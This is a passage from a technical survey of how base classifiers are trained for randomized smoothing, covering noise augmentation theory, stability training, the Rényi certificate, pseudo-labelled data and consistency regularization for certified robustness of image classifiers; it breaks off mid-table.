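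For images, however, the bound is uninformative. With Gaussian noise, the reduction for smoothing is the median length of a noise vector at the smoothing noise level, and the reduction for training is at least the median length at the training noise level. On CIFAR-10, with both noise levels at 0.5, the two reductions add up to at least 55. No two CIFAR-10 images can be more than 55.4 apart, so no region can contain a ball of radius 55, and the bound on the excess risk is therefore 100%.

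### An example where noise training lowers the error

Pal and Sulam also prove that noise training can help when regions of the same class lie close together. In their one-dimensional example, inputs are spread evenly from −0.25 to 0.25. Those between −0.02 and 0.02 belong to class 0 and the rest to class 1, so class 1 makes up 92% of the data and occupies two regions separated by a gap of 0.04. Points outside the data range count as class 0. The training and smoothing noise are both uniform, with total widths of 0.1 and 0.93 respectively.

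The clean-trained classifier is right on every input. But the smoothing noise is so wide that its window at x = 0 covers both class-1 regions, the gap between them and empty space on each side. The two class-1 regions have a combined length of 0.46, just under half the window's length of 0.93, so class 0 wins the vote. Class 0 also wins at every other input, so the smoothed classifier misclassifies all of class 1.

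Noise training fills the gap. At x = 0, the training noise covers a width of 0.1, of which only 0.04 belongs to class 0, so the noise-trained classifier returns class 1 there. It now returns class 1 over the whole data range, a length of 0.50, which is enough for class 1 to win the vote.

| | Clean training | Noise training |
|---|---|---|
| Error of the base classifier | 0% | 8% |
| Share of votes for class 1 at x = 0 | 49.5% | 53.8% |
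| Share of votes for class 1 at x = ±0.25 | 45.7% | 50% (a tie, which counts as class 1) |
| Prediction of the smoothed classifier | class 0 everywhere | class 1 everywhere |
| Error of the smoothed classifier | 92% | 8% |

Widening the gap to 0.06 removes the benefit. Class 0 then fills 60% of the training-noise window at x = 0, so the noise-trained classifier still returns class 0 there. It has the same decision regions as the clean-trained classifier, and both have 88% error after smoothing.

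The example proves that noise training can lower the error, but the case is unusual because both smoothed classifiers ignore their input. Noise training only switches the constant answer from the rare class to the common one. The margin is also narrow, since class 1 would win the vote at x = 0 even without noise training if the smoothing width were below 0.92.

In a less contrived simulation, Pal and Sulam placed discs of radius 10 at random in a 100-by-100 square and varied the minimum gap between them. With a minimum gap of 3, no amount of training noise lowered the error at any smoothing level they tried. With smaller minimum gaps, some training noise lowered the error once the smoothing noise was strong enough.

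### How far the theory applies to images

The theory's main limitation is that it assumes perfect learning. A perfect clean-trained classifier assigns the right label everywhere, including to noisy images far from any clean one. A real network trained only on clean images has no examples there, which is the usual explanation for the collapse to 8% on CIFAR-10. The theory therefore leaves out the most important practical reason for noise training. It shows that noise training can distort the decision regions of a classifier that would have handled noise correctly without it.

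Pal and Sulam partly relax the assumption. Clean training still gives the lower excess risk, in both the best and the worst case, if the error in the learned probabilities stays below a fixed bound less than 0.5 and the distance between the spheres is more than twice the reach of the noise. But the error bound must hold at every point in the space, and there is no reason to expect a clean-trained image network to meet it on noisy images.

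A second difficulty is that the formula for the noise-trained classifier leaves out how common each clean input is. A noisy input z could have come from many clean inputs, and Bayes' rule weights each one by the probability of the noise that would turn it into z and by how common it is. Averaging h over the noise uses only the first weight, which is correct when clean inputs are equally common everywhere within reach of the noise. This holds in the middle of the one-dimensional example, and using the exact rule near the ends still gives an error of 8%. It does not hold for images, which occupy a tiny part of the space of possible pixel values. If the space around a class-1 sphere contained no data, the exact rule would label nearby noisy points as class 1, and noise training would enlarge the class-1 region instead of shrinking it.

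The theory also covers only two classes and only the error on clean inputs. Pal and Sulam suggest treating a problem with more classes as one class against all the others. The error under attack is at least as high as the clean error, but a method that reduces clean error may increase the error under attack.

### The training noise that gives the lowest clean error

Pal and Sulam also trained networks on MNIST and CIFAR-10 with Gaussian noise at many closely spaced levels between 0 and 1, then smoothed each network at a range of levels up to 1. They estimated the clean error from 100 noisy copies of each of the 10,000 MNIST test images, and from 200 copies of each of 4,000 CIFAR-10 test images. Training with some noise always gave a lower error than training with none, but the best amount often differed from the smoothing level σ.

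They read the first result as a sign that real images resemble their close-together case, but note that this does not follow from the theorems. The classifier's lack of exposure to noisy images would explain the result equally well.

The second result needs some caution because an accuracy near 66%, estimated from 4,000 images, has a standard error of about 0.75 percentage points, and results also vary between training runs. The best of many such estimates will often occur at a noise level other than σ, even if σ is the best choice. The size of the improvement is therefore more informative than the fact that the best level differed from σ.

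The finding is still compatible with that of Cohen and colleagues, because the two experiments measured different things. For clean accuracy, the true class only has to win the vote, but for a large certified radius it has to win nearly all of the votes.

For example, with two classes and σ = 0.5, two networks could give these shares to the true class on three images:

| | Votes for the true class | Certified radii | Clean accuracy | Certified accuracy at radius 0.5 |
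|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network A | 95%, 95%, 45% | 0.82, 0.82, none | 67% | 67% |
| Network B | 80%, 80%, 55% | 0.42, 0.42, 0.06 | 100% | 0% |

Network B has the lower clean error, but network A is far better at radius 0.5. Matched noise trains the network on the kind of noisy images that certification uses, which favours high vote shares. A different noise level could win a few more close votes but lower the shares on easy images.

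This does not fully resolve the disagreement, because certified accuracy at radius 0 is the same as clean accuracy, and matching did best overall in Cohen and colleagues' curves. However, a search over many closely spaced noise levels can find a small improvement that a coarser comparison misses.

Training noise equal to σ is the sensible starting point. Anyone who tunes it further should compare certified accuracy at the radius they care about, using images kept separate from the test set. Results from Cohen and colleagues suggest that too much training noise is better than too little.

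Some methods choose σ separately for each input, so no single training noise level matches the smoothing noise for every input, and the base classifier has to handle a range of levels. Pal and Sulam cite these methods as another departure from the standard recipe.

### Effects on individual classes and images

Noise training can lower the overall error even when the classifier can no longer recognize one of the classes. In the one-dimensional example, it reduces the smoothed classifier's error from 92% to 8%, but the resulting classifier gets every class-0 input wrong.

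Mohapatra, Ko and colleagues (2020) study this problem more generally in *Hidden Cost of Randomized Smoothing*. They prove that smoothing shrinks decision regions and that this makes accuracy uneven across classes. They also show that noise training does not necessarily solve the problem. Their proofs concern simple data distributions, and they measure a region by the smallest sphere that encloses it, or by a cone if the region extends to infinity in some directions. By this measure, a region can shrink even if it gains points that were previously outside it.

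How much smoothing shrinks a region depends on the region's shape. A half-space does not shrink, because smoothing does not move a flat boundary. A ball surrounded by another class can disappear, because its centre keeps its class only if at least half of the noise vectors are shorter than the ball's radius. In two dimensions, a disc of radius 1 disappears once σ exceeds 0.85. In the 3,072 dimensions of CIFAR-10, a ball needs a radius of about 28 to avoid disappearing at σ = 0.5. Real class regions are not balls, but the calculation shows how a compact class could lose accuracy while the class around it gains.

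Mohapatra and colleagues attribute the failure of noise training to inconsistent learning objectives. The training loss rewards the base classifier for labelling each noisy image correctly, whereas the smoothed classifier takes a majority vote over many noisy copies of an image. The vote shrinks the region of an enclosed class, so the base classifier would have to make that region larger to keep the class at its original size. The loss penalizes this because the larger region fits the noisy data less well. For the well-separated spheres, noise training instead shrinks each region, and the vote then shrinks it again.

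Similar losses can affect single images. Gao and colleagues model a noise-trained classifier as a weighted vote among the training images. At any point x, each image's label is weighted by the probability density of the noise that would move that image to x. When the noise is small, every image outweighs all the others combined at its own location, so the classifier can fit any set of labels. Above a threshold noise level, at least one image is outweighed by the others combined at its own location. If the others all share a label that differs from that image's, the classifier must misclassify it.

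The threshold depends on how closely the images are packed. If N images all lay at a distance D from one another, it would be

σ = D/√(2 ln(N − 1)).

With 50,000 images, as in the CIFAR-10 training set, and a distance of 10, this gives a threshold of about 2.15. That is well above the usual noise levels, so the threshold could not explain why smoothed classifiers lose accuracy at σ = 0.5 on such a dataset. Tight clusters of images would lower the threshold. Cao and Gong had claimed that noise is necessary only at prediction. Gao and colleagues explain this claim by arguing that the noise in that work was below the threshold.

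To test the idea, Gao and colleagues assigned random labels to the MNIST images and trained a network on them at several noise levels, repeating the process 30 times. Without noise, the network fitted all its training labels every time. As the training noise increased, it fitted fewer. Slower learning may account for part of the drop, since the training loss was also higher with noise.

With the real labels, accuracy on the training and test images fell as the noise increased, but the gap between the two accuracies narrowed. A network that cannot memorize isolated labels is less likely to learn labelling mistakes, but more likely to misclassify a correctly labelled example that looks unlike the rest of its class.

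## Stability training, which ties the noisy prediction to the clean one

Noise augmentation trains the network to name the class of an image even when noise has hidden most of the evidence for it. Stability training applies the label only to the clean image, and trains the network to make the same prediction on a noisy copy. The loss for an image x with label y is

−log F_y(x) + λE[D(F(x), F(x + ε))], where ε ~ N(0, σ²I).

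The first term is the cross-entropy loss on the clean image. The stability term uses D to measure the difference between the class probabilities on the clean image and those on a noisy copy. The regularization weight λ scales this difference.

Stability training uses the network's current prediction on the clean image, rather than the label, as the target for the noisy copy. For a photograph of a cat, that target might be 70% cat and 30% dog, whereas noise augmentation would use "cat" with probability 1. If the network mistakes the clean photograph for a dog, the stability term trains it to classify the noisy copies as dogs too. Training can also reduce the stability term by moving the clean prediction towards the noisy one. A network that gave every image the same probabilities would be perfectly stable, and only the label loss works against that outcome.

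Researchers have used two versions of D:

- **Cross-entropy:** −Σ_k F_k(x) log F_k(x + ε)
- **Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:** Σ_k F_k(x) log(F_k(x)/F_k(x + ε))

The KL divergence is zero when the two predictions are identical. The cross-entropy equals the KL divergence plus the entropy of the clean prediction, which measures how uncertain that prediction is. The cross-entropy version therefore also rewards confidence on the clean image.

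Each training step runs the network on a clean and a noisy copy of every image, so it takes about twice as much compute as noise augmentation with one noisy copy.

### Origin in image compression and cropping

Zheng, Song and colleagues introduced stability training in *Improving the Robustness of Deep Neural Networks via Stability Training* (2016) to keep a network's output almost the same when someone compresses, resizes or crops a photograph. In one of their examples, a network gives the class "fox" a score of 27% on one video frame and 63% on a neighbouring frame that looks identical. They trained with Gaussian noise as a general substitute for such distortions, because training on one kind of distortion does not protect a network against the others.

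Stability training uses the labels only with the clean images because noise augmentation had reduced performance. On a task that ranks images by similarity, the network scored 7,312 without augmentation, 6,300 with training noise of 0.1 and 5,065 with training noise of 0.2. Stability training raised the score slightly, to 7,368.

On ImageNet, stability training left accuracy on the original images almost unchanged, at 77.9% compared with 77.8% without it. It helped more on heavily compressed JPEG images, raising accuracy from 75.1% to 75.7% at quality 50 and from 61.1% to 67.9% at quality 10. To save computation, Zheng and colleagues first trained the network normally, then fine-tuned only its final layers with the stability loss. They found this worked as well as using the loss on the whole network from the start.

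These experiments measured average performance under common distortions and gave no guarantee against an attacker. Zheng and colleagues applied the classification loss only to clean images because they needed the network to stay accurate on them. That reason is weaker in randomized smoothing, where the base classifier runs only on noisy images.

### The Rényi certificate

Li, Wang and colleagues (2018), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness with Additive Noise*, combined stability training with smoothing. Their certificate came after PixelDP and before the tight guarantee of Cohen and colleagues. It uses the Rényi divergence, a measure of how much two probability distributions differ. For an order ρ greater than 1, the divergence of P from Q is

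D_ρ(P‖Q) = (1/(ρ − 1)) log E[(P(z)/Q(z))^ρ], with z drawn from Q.

(The usual letter for the order is α, which here already stands for the failure probability of CERTIFY.) The proof has four steps:

1. The Rényi divergence between the Gaussian clouds of noisy copies around x and x + δ is ρ‖δ‖²/(2σ²).
2. Running the base classifier on both clouds cannot increase the divergence, because no computation makes two distributions easier to tell apart. The class probabilities at x and x + δ therefore differ by at most this amount.
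3. To change the leading class, an attacker must shift the class probabilities by some minimum divergence. The cheapest shift makes the two leading classes equally likely and rescales the others in proportion. Its divergence is −log(1 − p_A − p_B + 2M), where M = ((p_A^(1−ρ) + p_B^(1−ρ))/2)^(1/(1−ρ)) is a generalized mean of p_A and p_B.
4. The prediction cannot change while the divergence in step 1 is below the minimum in step 3. Solving for ‖δ‖ and choosing the best order gives the certified radius R:

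R² = max over ρ > 1 of −(2σ²/ρ) log(1 − p_A − p_B + 2M).

With σ = 0.5 and p_B = 1 − p_A, the three certificates give these radii:

| p_A | PixelDP | Rényi | Tight radius σΦ⁻¹(p_A) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.20 | 0.52 | 0.64 |
| 0.99 | 0.28 | 0.95 | 1.16 |
| 0.999 | 0.28 | 1.29 | 1.55 |

The Rényi radius is a little over four-fifths of the tight one in each row. Unlike the PixelDP radius, it keeps growing as p_A approaches 1. Li and colleagues therefore used stability training, with the cross-entropy form of D, to make predictions more reliable under noise. The same argument with Laplace noise gives a certificate for the sum of the absolute pixel changes that is tight for two classes.

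### Results with the Rényi certificate

Li and colleagues used small networks, with two convolutional layers for MNIST and seven for CIFAR-10. They compared their results with those of Wong and colleagues, whose method uses linear programming to bound the network's outputs and trains the network to improve that bound. Wong and colleagues also built cascades, which are sequences of robust classifiers.

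| Method | MNIST, clean | MNIST, radius 1.58 | CIFAR-10, clean | CIFAR-10, radius 0.14 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wong and colleagues, single network | 88.2% | 43.5% | 61.2% | 53.0% |
| Wong and colleagues, cascade | 81.4% | 74.6% | 68.8% | 58.7% |
| Stability training with smoothing | 98.9% | 69.0% | 80.5% | 65.6% |

Smoothing with stability training had much higher clean accuracy on both datasets, and the highest certified accuracy on CIFAR-10. However, the linear-programming bound is certain, whereas Li and colleagues based their guarantees on 95% confidence intervals and multiplied their accuracies by 0.95 to allow for errors.

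Li and colleagues also report a certified accuracy of 51% on MNIST at radius 1.4 with σ = 0.7. Certified accuracy cannot rise with the radius, so this result and the 69.0% at radius 1.58 cannot come from the same classifier.

On ImageNet, Li and colleagues achieved higher certified accuracy than PixelDP. Both the certificate and the training method differed, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of stability training. They also attacked their MNIST and CIFAR-10 classifiers directly. These classifiers were slightly less accurate under small attacks than those trained with TRADES, a leading form of adversarial training, but more accurate under large ones.

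### Adding unlabelled images

The stability term needs no label, so it can also use unlabelled images. Carmon, Raghunathan and colleagues (2019), in *Unlabeled Data Improves Adversarial Robustness*, tested this with the KL form of D, λ = 6 and σ = 0.25. Their method, robust self-training, has three steps:

1. Train an ordinary classifier on the 50,000 labelled CIFAR-10 training images. Theirs was 96.0% accurate on clean test images.
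2. Use this classifier to assign labels, called pseudo-labels, to 500,000 additional images.
3. Train a new network on both sets with the full stability loss, treating the pseudo-labels as true labels.

The additional images came from 80 Million Tiny Images, which also supplied the CIFAR-10 images. Carmon and colleagues first removed near-duplicates of the CIFAR-10 test images. Most of the collection falls outside the CIFAR-10 classes, so they trained another classifier to pick out relevant images. Many of the chosen "frog" and "deer" images showed neither animal.

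Carmon and colleagues ran two comparisons to separate the effect of the data from that of the loss. They measured the effect of the data by training the same network, a Wide ResNet 28-10, with the same loss but only the labelled images. They measured the effect of the loss by training a ResNet-110 on the labelled images alone, once with noise augmentation and once with stability training.

| Change | Clean accuracy | Certified accuracy |
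|---|---|---|
| Add 500,000 pseudo-labelled images | 77.9% to 80.7% | 58.6% to 63.8% at radius 0.435 |
| Replace noise augmentation with stability training | down about 3 points | up 13 points at radius 0.5 |

The extra images improved both measures, while changing the loss reduced clean accuracy somewhat but brought a large gain at radius 0.5. The larger network showed a similar tradeoff, with noise augmentation doing better at radii below 0.25 and stability training doing better at larger radii. The network with extra images also trained for eight times as many steps as its baseline, but this probably does not explain its advantage, because the baseline did not improve when Carmon and colleagues trained it for two or four times as long.

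Pseudo-labels mattered more than the label-free stability term. When Carmon and colleagues applied only the stability term to the unlabelled images, the gains were much smaller. Using pseudo-labels gave 3 to 6 points more accuracy across their experiments with noise and with adversarial training. Noise augmentation could also use pseudo-labelled images, so the benefit of extra data is probably not specific to stability training.

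Imperfect pseudo-labels helped almost as much as true labels. Carmon and colleagues tested this on SVHN, a dataset of photographed house numbers, by hiding the labels of 531,000 extra training images. Certified accuracy at radius 0.435 was 65.0% without the extra images, 69.7% with pseudo-labels and 70.0% with the true labels.

The relevance of the images mattered more. On CIFAR-10, adding a set of images that was only 20% relevant made the smoothed classifier worse than adding none, while a set that was 80% relevant worked about as well as the full selected set. A random subset of 100,000 selected images gave roughly half the benefit of all 500,000.

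### Does stability training beat noise augmentation?

Li and colleagues state that stability training generally works better than Gaussian augmentation and cite their certified accuracy curves for MNIST and CIFAR-10 as evidence. But they label the comparison curve only "without stability training" and do not say how they trained that network.

If the experiment only removed the stability term, the comparison network was trained on clean images alone. Such networks perform very poorly under smoothing, so almost any training with noise would beat them, and the curves would not be evidence about augmentation. If the comparison network did train on noisy images, the curves would support the claim. The first reading is more likely because the experiment is described as an ablation, which normally means removing one component.

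Jeong and Shin (2020), in *Consistency Regularization for Certified Robustness of Smoothed Classifiers*, compared the two methods directly. They used a ResNet-110 on CIFAR-10, the cross-entropy form of D and the standard certification procedure with 100,000 samples. For each σ, they tried λ = 1, 2, 5, 10 and 20 and reported the value with the highest average certified radius (ACR). The rows below ACR give certified accuracy in percent:

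| | σ = 0.25, augmentation | σ = 0.25, stability (λ = 2) | σ = 0.5, augmentation | σ = 0.5, stability (λ = 2) | σ = 1.0, augmentation | σ = 1.0, stability (λ = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACR | 0.424 | 0.421 | 0.525 | 0.521 | 0.542 | 0.526 |
| Radius 0 | 76.6 | 72.3 | 65.7 | 60.6 | 47.2 | 43.5 |
| Radius 0.25 | 61.2 | 58.0 | 54.9 | 51.5 | 39.2 | 38.9 |
| Radius 0.5 | 42.2 | 43.3 | 42.8 | 41.4 | 34.0 | 32.8 |
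| Radius 0.75 | 25.1 | 27.3 | 32.5 | 32.5 | 27.8 | 27.0 |
| Radius 1.0 | 0 | 0 | 22.0 | 23.9 | 21.6 | 23.1 |
| Radius 1.5 | 0 | 0 | 8.3 | 9.6 | 14.0 | 15.4 |
| Radius 2.0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 10.0 | 7.8 |

Stability training lowered clean accuracy by 4 to 5 points and raised certified accuracy by 1 to 2 points at some larger radii. At σ = 1.0, it fell behind again at the largest radii. ACR was nearly tied at the two lower noise levels, and the small differences may be due to chance because each figure comes from a single training run.

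The search over λ was also coarse. The full results, with clean accuracy in brackets, were:

| λ | ACR at σ = 0.25 | ACR at σ = 0.5 | ACR at σ = 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.408 (71.6%) | 0.496 (61.1%) | 0.526 (43.5%) |
| 2 | 0.421 (72.3%) | 0.521 (60.6%) | 0.414 (17.0%) |
| 5, 10 or 20 | 0.102 (10.7%) | 0.206 (10.8%) | 0.381 (10.0%) |

At the two lower noise levels, ACR was still rising from λ = 1 to λ = 2, but training failed completely at λ = 5, so a value in between might have beaten augmentation. At σ = 1.0, the best λ might be below 1.

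Several differences could separate these results from the claim of Li and colleagues:

- **The certificate** is an unlikely cause. When p_B = 1 − p_A, the Rényi radius and the tight radius both rise with p_A, so switching between them changes the size of the radii but not which of two networks has the larger one on a given image.
- **The metric** could matter, because stability training loses at small radii and wins at some larger ones. A comparison at one radius can therefore favour either method.
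- **The network** can reverse a small difference. At σ = 0.5, Jeong and Shin found that stability training lowered ACR from 0.524 to 0.499 on ResNet-20 but raised it from 0.494 to 0.497 on DenseNet-40. It lowered clean accuracy on both, by 7 and 8.5 points.
- **The dataset** also matters. On MNIST, stability training was slightly better at every noise level. Averaged over five runs, it raised ACR from 0.911 to 0.915 at σ = 0.25, from 1.558 to 1.572 at σ = 0.5 and from 1.618 to 1.634 at σ = 1.0. These gains are several times the standard deviation between runs.

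The MNIST results agree with what Li and colleagues found on one of their datasets, but the gains are 1% or less. The large improvement they describe is easier to explain if their comparison network was trained without noise.

The 13-point gain found by Carmon and colleagues conflicts more seriously with Jeong and Shin's result, a gain of only 1.1 points at the same radius of 0.5. Both groups trained a ResNet-110 on CIFAR-10 at σ = 0.25, and Carmon and colleagues' comparison network definitely used noise augmentation.

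### The demand for accuracy on clean images

Jeong and Shin attribute the weak CIFAR-10 results to the label loss on clean images. Stability training requires the network to classify both clean and noisy images well, which is harder than classifying noisy images alone. Doing well on clean images has no direct benefit, because smoothing never uses the network's prediction on a clean image.

The MNIST results fit this explanation. Handwritten digits are easy enough for one network to classify well with and without noise, so the additional requirement should do little harm.

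In *Achieving Generalizable Robustness of Deep Neural Networks by Stability Training*, Laermann, Samek and Strodthoff (2019) compared the two methods without smoothing, training a ResNet-18 on 200 ImageNet classes and testing it at a range of noise levels. The best augmented network beat stability training only around the noise level of 0.05 for which they had selected it. Stability training did better at other levels and depended less on the choice of settings. This is useful when the distortion is unknown, but smoothing uses a noise level chosen in advance, and augmentation can do best at the level it was tuned for.

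None of these experiments tests the explanation directly. A direct test would add the clean-image label loss to noise augmentation, without the stability term, and check whether certified accuracy falls. Jeong and Shin plot the network's margin for the correct class over 10,000 noisy copies of one MNIST image. Stability training does not make the margin noticeably more consistent on that image, but the plot does not identify the cause.

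The explanation also does not fully account for the result of Carmon and colleagues. Their loss imposes the same requirement on clean images, yet certified accuracy at radius 0.5 rose sharply.

### Cross-entropy or KL divergence

In the two ResNet-110 experiments, Carmon and colleagues used the KL divergence for D with λ = 6, while Jeong and Shin used cross-entropy with λ = 2. Their learning-rate schedules and other training settings also differed, but the form of D could have a large effect.

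Suppose that there are two classes and that the network gives the true class the same probability on the clean image and on every noisy copy. The KL term is then zero, while the cross-entropy term still charges λ times the entropy. The total loss is:

| Probability of the true class | KL, any λ | Cross-entropy, λ = 2 | Cross-entropy, λ = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.08 | 2.53 | 3.08 | 3.92 |
| 0.37 | 0.99 | 2.31 | 4.29 |
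| 0.90 | 0.11 | 0.76 | 1.73 |

With KL, or with cross-entropy at λ = 2, the loss falls steadily as the probability of the true class increases. With cross-entropy at λ = 5, the loss rises as that probability goes from about 0.08 to 0.37. A network that starts in this range can lower its loss by becoming more confident in the wrong class, and gradient descent from anywhere below 0.37 can get stuck near 0.08. In this two-class calculation, the problem occurs once λ exceeds about 3.6.

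Jeong and Shin's failed networks look like an extreme case of this. Their certified accuracy was about 10% at every radius up to the sampling ceiling, like that of a constant classifier. At σ = 0.25 and 0.5, the failure began between λ = 2 and λ = 5, as the calculation suggests. At σ = 1.0, accuracy had already fallen to 17% at λ = 2, so the calculation leaves out something important at heavy noise. Carmon and colleagues trained successfully with KL at λ = 6.

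The form of D also affects the clean prediction, which is the target for the noisy copies. Suppose again that there are two classes, and that the log-odds of the true class, log(p/(1 − p)), average 1 over the noisy predictions, which corresponds to a probability p of 0.73. If the network can set its clean prediction freely, the KL loss with λ = 6 is lowest when the clean probability is about 0.77. The cross-entropy loss is lowest when it is 1, whatever λ is.

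Under KL, the target therefore stays close to the average of the noisy predictions, and the stability term mainly penalizes differences between predictions on noisy copies, as consistency regularization does directly. Under cross-entropy, the target moves towards the label, and the stability term becomes almost the same as noise augmentation with weight λ. That would explain why Jeong and Shin found little difference between stability training and augmentation, and why Carmon and colleagues found a large one.

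The experimental evidence for this account is mixed. In experiments without pseudo-labels, Carmon and colleagues added an entropy penalty on the unlabelled images to the KL term. With adversarial perturbations in place of noise, clean accuracy fell from 81.5% with no penalty to 60.0% at a penalty weight of 0.6 and 19.1% at a weight of 3. But with Gaussian noise, a larger penalty raised certified accuracy at large radii and lowered it at small ones.

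Carmon and colleagues also treated the clean prediction as a fixed target, so that the regularization term could no longer change it. This did not affect performance, although the account above implies it should have. The test used a smaller network and unlabelled images, so it does not rule out an effect in ordinary stability training. Repeating Jeong and Shin's comparison with the KL form and values of λ between 2 and 6 would show how much of the conflict comes from the choice of D.

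## Consistency regularization, which ties noisy predictions to each other

Consistency regularization drops the clean image that stability training relies on. It runs the network on several noisy copies of a training image and penalizes differences between the resulting predictions. Jeong and Shin developed it for randomized smoothing, as an addition to noise augmentation. The loss for an image x with label y is

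E[−log F_y(x + ε)] + λE[−Σ_k F̂_k(x) log F_k(x + ε)], where F̂(x) = E[F(x + ε)].

The label loss is the same as in noise augmentation. The consistency term is the cross-entropy between F̂(x), the mean prediction over all noisy copies, and the prediction on each copy. It does not use the label.

### The argument for the loss

Jeong and Shin start from the error they would like to minimize, which is the share of images that g fails to classify correctly with a certified radius R of at least r. Either g gets the image wrong, or g gets it right with too small a radius:

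robust error = P(g(x) ≠ y) + P(g(x) = y and R < r).

Zhai and colleagues had already split the error this way for MACER. Jeong and Shin rely on the label loss to reduce the clean error, P(g(x) ≠ y). They are assuming that this works, because cross-entropy on noisy copies is only a proxy for the error of a majority vote. The rest of their argument concerns correct predictions that a small perturbation could change.

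The radius is σΦ⁻¹(p_A), so it falls below r exactly when p_A falls below Φ(r/σ). Dropping the requirement that g be right can only add images to the count, which gives the bound

P(g(x) = y and R < r) ≤ P(p_A < Φ(r/σ)).

For example, at σ = 0.5 and r = 0.5, Φ(r/σ) is 0.84, so the right-hand side is the share of images on which the most common class gets less than 84% of the votes.

The bound is zero if F gives the same output on every noisy copy of each image. The base classifier then always returns the same class, p_A is 1, and the radius exceeds any r. Gradient descent cannot minimize the bound directly because the votes have no useful gradient. F does have one, so Jeong and Shin aim to make its outputs the same across noisy copies instead.

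The last step is the weakest. Perfect consistency removes all fragile answers, but a real network never reaches it, and a small increase in consistency does not necessarily make the network more robust. A conference reviewer asked Jeong and Shin to state this gap more clearly, because two networks can have the same p_A but different cross-entropies.

### What the entropy term prevents

The consistency term has two parts. Writing log F_k as log F̂_k − log(F̂_k/F_k) turns it into

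E[KL(F̂(x) ‖ F(x + ε))] + H(F̂(x)),

where H(F̂) = −Σ_k F̂_k log F̂_k is the entropy of the mean prediction. The KL divergence measures disagreement between the copies.

The KL divergence alone is a poor measure of p_A. Suppose there are two classes, and the network gives the true class a probability of 0.51 on half of the noisy copies and 0.49 on the other half. The KL term is only 0.0002, yet the vote is tied and the certified radius is zero. A network can always reduce disagreement by moving its predictions toward uniform. The entropy term penalizes this. In the example it is 0.69, the highest possible value for two classes. *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift* (2025) describes the method as seeking outputs that are stable and far from uniform.

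With the entropy included, the loss does control p_A. Jeong and Shin point out that it is calibrated, meaning that the predictions which minimize it also minimize the share of stray votes. A short calculation extends this to losses above the minimum. Let L be the consistency loss on one image and c the class with the highest mean probability. On any copy where f returns another class, F_c is at most 1/2, so that copy contributes at least F̂_c log 2. The entropy is at least −log F̂_c, so F̂_c is at least e^(−L). The share of stray copies is therefore at most

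Le^L/log 2.

A loss of 0.10 ensures a p_A of at least 0.84, which gives a radius of 0.5 at σ = 0.5. Guaranteeing a radius of 1.5 requires a loss below 0.001. These conditions are sufficient but far from necessary, because a network's confidence can vary across noisy copies without changing the predicted class for any of them.

There are two versions of the loss. In a preprint, Jeong and Shin gave the KL divergence and the entropy the same weight λ, as in the formula at the start. The published version uses

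λE[KL(F̂(x) ‖ F(x + ε))] + ηH(F̂(x))

and usually keeps η at 0.5 while varying λ. The two versions behave differently when λ is large.

### The training step

Training follows the procedure for noise augmentation, but with m = 2 independent noisy copies of each image and a different loss:

1. Run the network on both copies and average the two vectors of class probabilities to estimate F̂.
2. Compute the cross-entropy of each prediction against the label, and take the mean.
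3. Compute the KL divergence from F̂ to each prediction, take the mean, and multiply by λ.
4. Add these two results and η times the entropy of F̂.

The second copy roughly doubles the computation needed for training, but the method needs at least two copies. With only one, the estimate of F̂ would be the single prediction itself, so the KL divergence would always be zero and only the entropy penalty would remain.

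Using two noisy copies still underestimates the disagreement, because each prediction makes up half of the mean it is compared with. On average, the squared distance between one prediction and the mean of m predictions is (m − 1)/m times the true variance. That fraction is 0 for one copy, 1/2 for two, 3/4 for four and 7/8 for eight. The KL term shrinks by roughly the same factor when the predictions are close together.

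### Squared differences and the input gradient

A simpler way to measure disagreement is the squared difference between the predictions on two noisy copies, ‖F(x + ε₁) − F(x + ε₂)‖². Its expected value has an exact meaning. For each class k, the two probabilities are independent draws from the same distribution, so

E[(F_k(x + ε₁) − F_k(x + ε₂))²] = 2E[F_k(x + ε)²] − 2(E[F_k(x + ε)])² = 2 Var F_k(x + ε).

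At every noise level, the expected squared difference, summed over the classes, is twice the total variance of the prediction under noise.

If the noise is small, F_k(x + ε) is close to F_k(x) + ∇F_k(x)ᵀε, which has variance σ²‖∇F_k(x)‖². The expected squared difference is then about

2σ² Σ_k ‖∇F_k(x)‖².

This is the same kind of penalty on the input gradient that Bishop derived for noise augmentation. Athiwaratkun, Finzi and colleagues (2018), in *There Are Many Consistent Explanations of Unlabeled Data*, obtained half this value by comparing one noisy copy with the clean image. They also apply the analysis to two noisy copies, but a footnote gives the difference of the two noise vectors as 2 times a standard noise vector. The correct factor is √2, which makes the penalty twice that for one noisy copy. A similar small-noise analysis in *Diverse Gaussian Noise Consistency Regularization for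 Robustness and Uncertainty Calibration* (2021) finds that consistency with the clean image reduces both the gradient and the curvature of the loss.

At the noise levels used for smoothing, the gradient is a poor guide to the variance. In the earlier example, a two-class network has a margin of 5 on the clean image, which falls to zero at a distance of 0.2. At σ = 0.01, the gradient formula is within about 10% of the true expected squared difference. At σ = 0.5, it gives 0.03, while the true value is about 0.79. The clean prediction is so confident that its gradient is nearly zero, but the predictions on noisy copies swing between the two classes. Consistency regularization penalizes those swings directly, so it does not depend on the approximation.

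### Ablations on MNIST

Jeong and Shin compared three forms of the loss on MNIST at σ = 1.0. Noise augmentation alone had an ACR of 1.620 and a clean accuracy of 96.4%. The table gives the ACR for each form, with clean accuracy in brackets:

| Consistency loss | λ = 5 | λ = 20 | λ = 50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Squared difference | 1.732 (94.9%) | 1.677 (93.6%) | 1.603 (92.5%) |
| KL divergence | 1.729 (95.2%) | 1.713 (94.0%) | 1.707 (93.4%) |
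| KL divergence and entropy (η = 0.5) | 1.740 (95.0%) | 1.720 (93.0%) | 0.456 (15.2%) |

At λ = 5, every form improves ACR by at least 0.109 over augmentation, and the forms differ by at most 0.011. Most of the benefit therefore comes from penalizing disagreement, whichever form is used. Jeong and Shin conclude that the entropy term is important, because the other two forms never matched the best ACR and often pushed predictions towards uniform when λ was large. The 0.011 difference is probably real, since the standard deviation of ACR between training runs was about 0.002. But at λ = 50, the KL form still worked, while the form with the entropy term failed.

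The squared difference weakens faster than the KL divergence as λ grows, although equal values of λ do not mean equal strength. The squared difference never exceeds 2, while the KL divergence has no upper limit and becomes very large when a class has almost no probability for one noisy copy but a high probability for another.

More noisy copies per image helped slightly:

| Noisy copies (m) | ACR at σ = 0.25 | ACR at σ = 0.5 | ACR at σ = 1.0 |
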